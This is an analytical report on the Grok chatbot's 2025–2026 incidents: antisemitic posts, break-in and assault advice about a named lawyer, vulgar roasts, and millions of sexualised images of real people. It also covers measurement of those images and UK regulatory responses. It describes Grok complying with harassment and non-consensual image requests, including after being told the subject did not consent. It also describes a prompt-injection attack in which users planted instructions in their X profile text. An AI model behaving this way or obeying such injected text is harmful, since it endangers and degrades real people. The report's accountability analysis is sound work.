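Grok's antisemitic posts started with a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had celebrated the deaths of children in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok applied the name to a woman in a screenshot and said the surname fitted a pattern. The screenshot appeared to come from a video that NPR found on TikTok from as early as 2021, so the woman probably had nothing to do with the account or the flood.

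Several users asked Grok to explain its remark about the surname. CBS News quoted an answer that linked Jewish surnames to left-wing extremism. Another user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. When someone asked why, its reply recommended rounding people up and putting them in camps. Grok also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into calling for a second Holocaust.

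Other users asked Grok about committing violence against Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and Democrat with about 100,000 followers on X, where he often argues about politics. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that one user asked Grok how to break into Stancil's house. The reply listed things to bring and used the times of his recent posts to estimate when he would be asleep. The same user then asked how to sexually assault him, and Grok again gave advice. More users joined in. According to a Minnesota Star Tribune column preserved by the AI Incident Database, Grok had previously refused such requests, and Stancil had counted hundreds of these posts by the end of the day. The posts appeared weeks after a gunman killed a Minnesota lawmaker.

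On Tuesday, Grok stopped posting text and replied only with images, then stopped posting images too. X deleted many of the posts, but Stancil and others had already taken screenshots.

### How well the two explanations fit

Musk wrote on Wednesday that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. This fits the posts about Stancil, which users had requested in detail, and the answer about Hitler, which the question invited. It does not explain the first remark about the surname, which surprised users enough that they asked about it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some posts with Nazi references came without such prompting. If Grok had previously refused to write violent fantasies about Stancil, a tendency to comply also does not explain why it stopped refusing that day.

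xAI's explanation does offer a reason. It said that the update had brought back a set of old instructions, and that experiments had identified three harmful passages. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of refusing.

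This is plausible because the model's replies depend on the thread as well as its instructions, and an instruction to match the thread's tone makes abuse more likely when the thread is abusive. Once Grok has posted something hateful, that post can also influence its next reply. Zvi Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* describes a similar spiral, in which a model that has produced one extreme statement then predicts what the writer of such a statement would say next.

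Mowshowitz also reported that only the public Grok account seemed to have gone wrong, not the version people used privately. If so, the fault probably lay in the public account's instructions or code rather than in the language model alone. This evidence is fairly weak, because few outsiders see private chats and trolls had less reason to provoke Grok there.

However, xAI's account is incomplete. The Daily Dot (2025) reported that users had found strange Grok posts from as early as 5 July, before both Sunday's new lines and the update that xAI blamed. On Tuesday night, xAI also deleted the line about politically incorrect claims, which was not among the three passages in its apology. It may have done this as a precaution while still looking for the cause. But The Decoder reported that the line soon returned in a stricter form, which called for empirical evidence rather than anecdotes.

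Sunday's instructions clearly affected Grok's politics. In New York Times tests summarised by The Decoder, Grok reversed its answer about political violence after the change. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though not on social issues such as abortion. These results do not show that the same instructions made Grok praise Hitler. Mowshowitz was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have made them do so, and suspected that xAI had also retrained Grok's model. Musk's later remarks gave some support to the idea that the model was part of the problem. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative (2025) reported.

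Grok's own explanations are not conclusive, because a language model cannot reliably report how its developer has changed it. When Grok posted that Musk's "recent tweaks" had reduced its "woke filters", some users took this as a confession. Screenshots are also incomplete evidence, because a message to Grok can contain instructions that other people cannot see.

Most likely, users did exploit Grok's compliance, and xAI's changes had made it much more compliant. The two accounts therefore overlap, though Musk emphasized the users' role and xAI emphasized a piece of code. xAI did not say in its apology who had approved the update or whether anyone had tested it. The review that xAI had promised in May either failed to catch the change or did not apply to it.

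The posts also affected the next model, Grok 4. On 15 July, xAI explained that when someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it would search the web because it had none, and could find the viral "MechaHitler" posts (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI changed the instructions again to prevent this.

### Tay and Grok compared

| | Tay | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| What users did | Got it to repeat slogans, and fed it abuse that it may have learned from | Asked leading questions, and requested violent posts about a named man |
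| What the company had changed | It had just released a chatbot designed to learn from the public | It had added new instructions, and an update had restored old ones |
| Who noticed | Possibly Twitter users before Microsoft | Users, in public; xAI says it noticed on the morning of 8 July |
| How long it lasted | Less than 24 hours | 16 hours from the update |
| Apology | Two days after launch | Three days after the posts |

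xAI was not much faster than Microsoft had been nine years earlier. If "morning" meant morning in California, at least three hours passed between xAI's noticing the posts and the end of the update. Its first public statement also said that it had acted "since being made aware of the content", which suggests that someone outside the company had reported it. Microsoft's speed is equally hard to judge. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, could not tell how closely the company had been watching Tay, or whether it had reacted to the messages themselves or to the public's complaints about them.

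Tay stayed offline except for its accidental return, but Grok was posting again within days, and xAI released Grok 4 on schedule the night after the posts. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned on the Wednesday but did not say whether Grok was the reason. Stancil considered suing. He told a local television station that Musk had made a decision about his product that led it "to predictably produce" such threats, according to TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk*.

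### Grok's abusive posts in 2026

Grok was still producing abusive posts the following year. In early March 2026, about two months after the scandal over its sexualised images, people began asking it for "vulgar" posts about football clubs. Grok generated posts that falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died, and mocked the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed eight Manchester United players. Both clubs complained to X, and the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible", as Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reported. A Sky News analysis found similar abuse of Islam and Hinduism.

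X deleted the posts that Sky News had flagged, but Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported on 9 March that others were still visible. That day Wifredo Fernández, a government affairs executive at X, accepted before a parliamentary committee that some responses had been unacceptable and said engineers were working to prevent a repeat, according to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026). Grok had already stopped answering some requests for vulgar comments, so X may have begun to block certain words.

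If it had, the block was incomplete. The next day, a user asked Grok in German for a vulgar "roast", or mocking insult, of the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter. Grok posted obscene abuse about her and then offered to write something more extreme or move on to someone else, according to Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026). By offering further insults, Grok did more than give in to a persistent troll.

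In August 2026, users targeted Musk by putting provocative text in their X profiles, which Grok then repeated in public posts. The posts included a baseless claim that Musk watched child sexual abuse material and a call to kill him. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) relayed this account from the technology site Futurism. The technique, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material that a model reads for some other purpose. Mowshowitz's record from July 2025 contains an earlier hint of the weakness, a user's complaint that Grok had tagged him in an unrelated thread and then cited his profile text as part of the reason.

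### Whether the companies should have expected this

Microsoft said in its defence that it had prepared for abuse but had missed this attack. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2016) argued that Microsoft should have known better because the field already had higher standards. But she gave the company credit for taking responsibility for its mistake, and contrasted it with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots who had told a conference that anyone who held him responsible for his bots misunderstood agency.

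Miller and colleagues went further, arguing that software that changes through contact with the public will always have some such vulnerability, so its developers should expect trouble even if they cannot predict its form. Three of them had written in 2008 that not knowing how a program would eventually behave did not excuse the people who deployed it. The group thought Microsoft should have tested Tay on volunteers in a controlled setting, with something like the review boards that approve university research on people.

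Their general principle is too broad by itself. If a developer is reckless whenever a program might do something unexpected, then every company that releases a chatbot is reckless, however careful it is. The narrower case against Microsoft is stronger, because Twitter already had plenty of trolls and a function that repeated their words in public was obviously open to abuse.

Miller and colleagues also believed that human monitoring in the first 24 hours would have kept all the offensive messages from the public. That is true only if a person had to approve each message before Tay posted it. Staff who only watched the account could have shortened the episode but not prevented it. Approving every message might have been practical for a short experiment, but not for a service as busy as Grok.

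Grok's parameters do not change as it answers people, so the argument about learning software does not apply to it directly. But xAI had more warning than Microsoft. It knew what had happened to Tay, and it had seen two changes to Grok's instructions go wrong within the previous five months. xAI said that the old instructions had come back unexpectedly. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that it wanted Grok to praise Hitler, but it does not explain why the company failed to test the update on a few hostile threads first. Its engineers found the three passages by experiment within four days. That was easier once they knew what to look for, but xAI could have predicted that people would try to provoke Grok into saying something outrageous.

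Mowshowitz accepted two points in xAI's favor, that critics had picked the worst examples and that users with unlimited attempts will sometimes get any chatbot to produce something terrible. In *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is'* (2025), Nate Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, told the Washington Post that tricking a chatbot into saying terrible things is less interesting unless it shows how the model normally performs. He added that Grok's normal performance is hard to identify because Musk had promised a chatbot that did not shy away from outrage. A company that makes such a promise will find it harder to blame users who ask for outrageous output.

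By 2026, the attacks were foreseeable. After its apology, xAI had given Grok instructions for dealing with users who tried to manipulate or provoke it, so the company expected such attempts. Musk also enjoyed Grok's insults, according to *Musk loves Grok's "roasts." Swiss official sues in attempt to neuter them* (2026). xAI may therefore have regarded a vulgar roast as intended output, at least until the target complained.

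Keller-Sutter filed her criminal complaint for defamation and insult against "persons unknown" because the user had given only an online name, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok's Sexist Outburst*. Reuters reported that she also asked whether those responsible at X had offered Grok knowing, or even intending, that people could use it to commit crimes. A professor at the University of St. Gallen told World Radio Switzerland that the user was the person most likely to face prosecution. The public prosecutor in Bern has opened an investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister's chatbot misogyny complaint*.

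## Grok's sexualised images of real people, December 2025 to January 2026

Thousands of people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures two months before it insulted Karin Keller-Sutter. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit any image on the platform with one click (Red Hot Cyber, *The Grok scandal*, 2026). Users could also reply to a post, tag Grok and describe a change, and Grok's account would post the altered picture in the thread. Many asked it to undress the people in ordinary photographs, who were mostly women.

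Demand jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

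*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. Grok generates its own posts, so this was not necessarily a statement by xAI. On 3 January, X's safety account warned that X would punish users for illegal content. The warning included no apology for the feature and no promise to change it, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

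X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January (8 January according to the Times). Subscribers could still use it to undress people, and Grok's website still made graphic images for free, according to a Futurism timeline. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also stopped users from generating such pictures of real people with Grok on X, but only in "those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). By then, several governments had opened investigations.

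### Why the design spread harm

Making a sexualised fake of a real person used to take several steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists them: finding a capable tool, obtaining a photograph of the target, generating the image in private and distributing it somewhere else. With Grok on X, a user could do all of this in one reply.

Fedorczyk (2026), in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse*, noted that Grok made these images "in response to simple user requests". A request could be a few words long, and users did not need a jailbreak prompt or any technical skill. Each request was also public, so anyone who saw one work could copy it.

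Users could ask Grok to sexualise a photograph of almost anyone. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Replies made up 95.3% of them, and 97.5% of those replies were under another person's post, so about 93% of all the mentions were responses to another user. Many of these people only wanted a question answered, but at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. In some cases, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with an innocent request to Grok, and strangers then asked for sexualised or degrading versions, which Grok produced.

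Grok's account then posted the result where the person in the photograph and her followers were likely to see it. A 31-year-old woman told Reuters that she had posted a picture of herself with her cat and then got notifications that users were asking Grok to undress her. She assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X, according to Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*. She could see the requests before the pictures existed, as victims of older tools rarely could, but that did not let her stop them.

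Women were the main targets. CIR's *Grok'd* analysed 1,625 abusive image requests collected on one day in early January. Of these, 72% were about women. Of the requests about women, 98% were sexualised, and of those about men, 66% were.

Fontana's team found that a request to change someone's clothes or pose could look harmless without the photograph it applied to, and that three-quarters of the abusive conversations they studied combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that checks only the words will miss many such requests. But xAI's system had the original photograph, the request and the finished picture, so xAI could have checked all three before Grok posted anything. The difficulty of judging subtle edits also does not explain why Grok followed plain requests to undress people.

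### Two counts of the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, and the New York Times each estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted.

| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok made in that time | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Images analysed | A random sample of 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January |
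| People counted | Men, women and children | Women |
| How they classified the images | An OpenAI model judged them, and people checked all those of children | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content, and people checked a selection |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million, including about 23,000 of children | At least 1.8 million |

CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised and 101 of them as likely showing children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then assumed that the shares were the same among all the images Grok had made. Its published totals of 3,002,712 and 23,338 imply that there were about 4.62 million:

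12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Another random sample of 20,000 would have given slightly different numbers. If *p* is the share found in a sample of *n* images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For the images of children, *p* is 0.505% and the margin is about 0.098 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 0.41% and 0.60%, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. For all sexualised images, the margin is about 0.66 points, or 31,000 images, either way. The sample was easily large enough to support an estimate of about 3 million, but not a figure as exact as 3,002,712.

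The two counts agree better than their totals suggest. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the 3 million images CCDH counted were of women, which is close to the Times's minimum of 1.8 million. The agreement is useful because CCDH was not neutral. Musk had sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and an appeal against the dismissal of that case was still pending in January. The Times used different models and a much larger set of images, but it applied a share measured over seven days to all nine days.

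### What sampling error leaves out

The margin of error covers only random sampling, not images the classifier mislabelled. CCDH used GPT-4.1-mini, which Red Hot Cyber reports had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that really belong in the category, with recall, the share of images in the category that the model flags. If the score applies to the "sexualised" label, the true total would be about 2.8 million with 92% precision and 98% recall, or about 3.2 million with 98% precision and 92% recall. Both combinations give the same F1 score, and either error would be about six times the sampling margin.

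An AI classifier later used by Fontana's team flagged 2,643 Grok conversations as abusive, but a human reader rejected 1,117 of them. The team was looking for something much rarer than CCDH was, so false alarms made up a larger share of what the classifier flagged. CCDH's check of the images of children would have removed most such false alarms, but it could not find children whom the model had mistaken for adults.

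CCDH's definition was also broad. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, and of people in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify, as would an ordinary swimwear advertisement. It would therefore be wrong to count all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The legal definition of CSAM is usually narrower, though some of the images may well have met it.

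Neither total shows how many of the images were non-consensual. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell how many images were edits of real photographs, how many of the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people shown had consented. Some users asked for pictures of themselves or of people who did not exist. The totals also do not give the number of victims, because one person could appear in many images.

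These gaps also weaken the Times's comparison of Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those were sexual videos of identifiable people, whereas the millions of Grok images included pictures of people in swimwear. Even so, if only one in fifty of the Times's 1.8 million images was a sexualised edit of a real woman without her consent, Grok would have produced 36,000 such edits in nine days.

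Musk said on 14 January that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, as Lawfare reported. That could be true and still be consistent with the counts, because most of the images of children that researchers described showed them in swimwear or other revealing clothes. But a week earlier, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove CSAM from the internet, had reported finding more extreme, criminal images of girls on a dark-web forum. The users who shared them said that they came from Grok, according to the organisation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026). Their claims do not prove that Grok made the images, though they had little obvious reason to lie.

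X was also slow to take images down. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public in posts on X, according to Holyrood. Engadget reported that after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

### Whether the blocks held

The measures made sexualised images much less common on X. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images it collected around the new year, but in less than 10% by 13 and 14 January (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). X announced its block on the 14th, so some of this fall probably came from the paywall or from unannounced changes. The Times found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's website and app continued to make far more explicit images than the public account had.

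For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested whether Grok would take account of a lack of consent. They gave it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to make the pictures sexually provocative or humiliating. They made up stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports the results.

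Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests from reporters. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. One reporter described a colleague as a survivor of childhood abuse who definitely did not consent. Grok made the pictures, and carried on after the reporter wrote that the man had seen them and was crying.

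On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. A gap this large between the two rounds would appear by chance about one time in ten if the underlying rate had stayed the same. Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate only seven times. Its other failures to comply included error messages, no response and pictures of someone else.

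The reporters did not ask for nudity or sex acts, and they chose the requests themselves, so the results do not measure how often Grok complied with ordinary users. But the test does rule out the excuse that Grok had no information that the person objected. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so a company could clearly train or filter a system to refuse them. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked for comment.

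Abuse also continued in public after all the announced measures were in place. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million Grok conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still analyse 50,041. They confirmed that in 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of those cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. The wording of a request is only a rough guide to consent, since a user can have permission to edit a friend's picture or can pretend to be the person shown.

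The figures of 65% of images in January and 3% in March do not show that abuse fell, because CCDH counted any picture of a person in swimwear, while Fontana's team counted only explicit requests that Grok had met. Fontana's team had no comparable data from before the blocks and do not claim to know whether abuse went up or down. Their figure could also be too low, because X may have already removed some of the images they could no longer open.

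They also found that a few users were responsible for much of the abuse. Of the 839 people who made the confirmed requests, 170 made more than one, and they accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for 20%. X had restricted image generation to subscribers by then, so it was presumably taking payments from most of these people and could have closed their accounts.

In June 2026, Wired found dozens of sexual fakes of celebrities and an American elected official still accessible on Grok's website, along with public guides to getting around the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Users could have made the images before the restrictions, so this is better evidence of poor removal than of failed blocks. By then, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had estimated its legal risks linked to Grok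 at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock-market launch.

### Whether users alone should bear the consequences

Musk said users were responsible for what they made. After a user compared criticising Grok to blaming a pen for what someone writes with it, Musk replied on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to Soap Central's *We’re not kidding*. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reported that X's terms of service from 15 January also made users responsible for the AI content they create.

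Musk was right that people who asked Grok to undress strangers deserve blame, but however much blame they deserve, xAI is no less to blame. Unlike a pen maker, xAI supplied a model that made the images itself, and Grok's account published them on a platform that belonged to the same corporate group. The comparison with uploading has a similar problem, because these images did not exist until Grok made them.

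The case against X is strongest for the period after 3 January. X knew about the problem by then, because it warned users that day, yet it left the feature open to everyone for nearly another week and to subscribers until 14 January. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. X may have benefited from the delay, but this does not show that it delayed for that reason.

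Whether the company was also to blame for the first few days depends on what its staff expected. Oregon and Virginia, which sued SpaceX and related companies in November 2026, allege that the weak safeguards were deliberate. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The states still have to prove these allegations.

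The company replied that the people who tried to make such images had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly when some succeeded. This may be true of people who followed the guides Wired found, but in early January a few plain words were often enough to produce them, and the company took 16 days to block the editing of real people.

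xAI has also taken its argument to court. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. A report from August, possibly about the same case, describes a suit against an Arkansas photographer whom xAI accuses of using pictures of clients, including minors. xAI argues that the photographer bears full legal responsibility, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026).

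For users to face consequences, the police must be able to find them, which depends partly on xAI. The company reports AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the American tip line for such material. The center has said that xAI almost always leaves out key information, making more than 90% of its reports useless (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

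## What regulators and lawmakers did after the Grok images

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked X for an explanation on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its block on the Grok account, Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. The investigation covered X, where the pictures had appeared, but not the separate Grok website and app, which xAI runs.

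### What the Online Safety Act left out

On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. The Act, which dates from 2023, is the main British law on harmful material online. It covers services where users see each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

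Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot makes. X has duties concerning an illegal image that Grok's account posts in a thread on X, because other users can see it. The duties on illegal content do not apply if the Grok app makes the same image for one person and no other user encounters it. If the image is pornographic, xAI must check that the user is an adult, but that does not protect the woman in the picture. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, but it was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

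The gap protected companies but not users. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a generated one, was already a crime in Britain. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* made it a crime from 6 February to create or request such an image of an adult without their consent. The police could then pursue a person for requesting one in the Grok app, but Ofcom had no power to ask whether xAI should have refused the request.

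The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, already had power over xAI, and on 3 February it opened an investigation of both xAI and X. It is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently in developing and deploying Grok, and whether they had safeguards against harmful edited images. A photograph of an identifiable person is normally personal data, so the law can apply even if a chatbot's edited version is never published.

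Many politicians and lawyers called the gap a loophole. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, argued that the word understates the problem, because Parliament designed the whole Act to limit the spread of content. For example, a platform's risk assessment has to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, but content in a private chat does not spread. Even when a chatbot searches the web, the duties probably cover what it finds but not what it writes. If ministers simply added chatbots to the list of regulated services, chatbots could face duties that hardly fit them.

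Rei-Anderson also worried about the opposite result, that a website hosting many downloadable models might have to assess each one for possible illegality, and that providers might monitor private conversations more closely. The concern about hosting sites is stronger, because OpenAI and other large providers already scan conversations automatically, and a legal duty would mainly increase that monitoring.

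### The case against X

According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), a platform must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent this, and remove such content swiftly once it knows about it. Ofcom can therefore find X in breach for assessing the risks badly or having poor safeguards, without proving that anyone at X saw a particular image. X cannot defend itself against such a finding by saying that no person reviewed the images.

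Ofcom's procedure is slow. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice with its evidence and let X respond before it makes a final decision. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it.

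On 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including those on non-consensual intimate images and CSAM. It had also been examining whether X kept children away from pornography, and had identified that in certain circumstances users who had not proved their age could still view age-restricted material. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set that part of the case aside without making any findings, and said it might return to it if new information emerged.

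Ofcom kept the part of the investigation about the images. The fault with the age checks was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the case. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had still not issued a provisional decision, but it planned to publish another update before the end of the year.

Meanwhile, Ofcom strengthened its general rules on intimate images. Ofcom (2026) told platforms in September that they should use hash matching, or something equally effective, by the end of the month. Hash matching turns known images into short digital fingerprints and checks new uploads against a database of them. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by late October the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into two unnamed adult sites. Several other services had blocked British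 visitors instead.

Hash matching works well against images that people upload repeatedly. It would have done little about Grok's images when they first appeared, because their fingerprints could not yet have been in any database. For new images, a platform has to rely on refusals by the model, filters that examine the image itself, or complaints.

### What the Crime and Policing Act changes

Parliament addressed the gap with the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The table also includes the earlier offence that applies to users.

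| Rule | Who is responsible, and for what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Offence of creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent | The user, for the request or the image | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Removal within 48 hours | Platforms and search services, for having systems that remove reported images in time | Enacted; Ofcom due to consult on its code by the end of 2026 |
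| Offence of making or supplying an intimate-image generator | The maker or supplier, and any director who consented | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Offence of making, possessing or supplying a CSAM generator | The maker, owner or supplier, and any director who consented | Not in force as of late August 2026 |
| Liability for crimes by senior managers | The company, when a senior manager commits an offence within their authority | In force since 29 June 2026 |
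| Power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services | Nobody yet; ministers can impose duties on providers | Power in force since 29 April 2026 |

The last row directly addresses Ofcom's problem. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act to reduce the harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit that Act's priority offences. The section defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if it mainly offers something else. Ministers could give such services the same duties as X, let Ofcom fine them, and include foreign companies with sufficient links to Britain. They could also exempt some kinds of service, which might address Rei-Anderson's point about sites that host models.

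Until ministers use this power, a provider such as xAI has no new duty under it. The Act requires ministers to report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the government opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the plans cover image and video generators and coding tools as well as conversational chatbots. The consultation will close more than a year after people began using Grok to undress strangers in images on X, and the new duties will come after that.

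The power also covers only illegal content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out that chatbots can produce dangerous material that is legal, including some material about self-harm. Ministers could use a separate Act from the same month to restrict children's access to particular services or features, but adults would have no equivalent protection.

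The 48-hour duty begins when someone reports an intimate image. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2026) described it as a backstop, because platforms must remove the image as soon as reasonably practicable rather than wait for the deadline. The clause in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) refers to "proportionate systems and processes designed to take down" reported images, so a platform whose system normally works might miss a single deadline without breaking the law. But Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that a company commits a crime if it fails to comply with a formal Ofcom order to meet its requirements on intimate images.

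This duty would have helped many of the women when Grok posted pictures of them under their own photographs, because they could see the pictures and report them. It does not help someone whose picture stays in a private chat, or who learns of it only after it has circulated elsewhere for weeks.

### The new offences for image generators

The offences for image generators apply before any victim complains. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply something, including a program or an online service, "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the company was supplying the thing for that use, so prosecutors do not have to prove what the company intended. The accused has a defence if they prove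 that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without the consent of the person shown.

An app that advertises its ability to undress people in photographs clearly meets the test. A general chatbot like Grok is a harder case, because most people use it for other things and a reasonable person might well say that xAI supplies it for those. A prosecutor could reply that the circumstances include what a company knows, and that a company supplies an editing tool partly for misuse if it keeps offering the tool after thousands of people have publicly misused it. The offence did not exist until June, so no court can apply it to Grok's pictures from January.

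The offence for CSAM generators carries up to five years in prison and will apply throughout the United Kingdom. Unlike the offence for adult images, it covers possession as well as making and supply. Osborne Clarke says it is aimed partly at models adapted to produce CSAM, since existing law covered the images but not the adapted model. Developers could also commit a crime by testing whether their own model can produce illegal images. The relevant part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now allows ministers to create a defence for testers they have authorised.

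The rule on senior managers makes it easier to hold a company responsible for their decisions. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their authority, the company commits it too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation. The rule will rarely help with a single harmful output, because no manager will have seen it, but it could matter if a manager knowingly approved the release of an unlawful tool.

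### The Lords' proposal to make unsafe chatbots a crime

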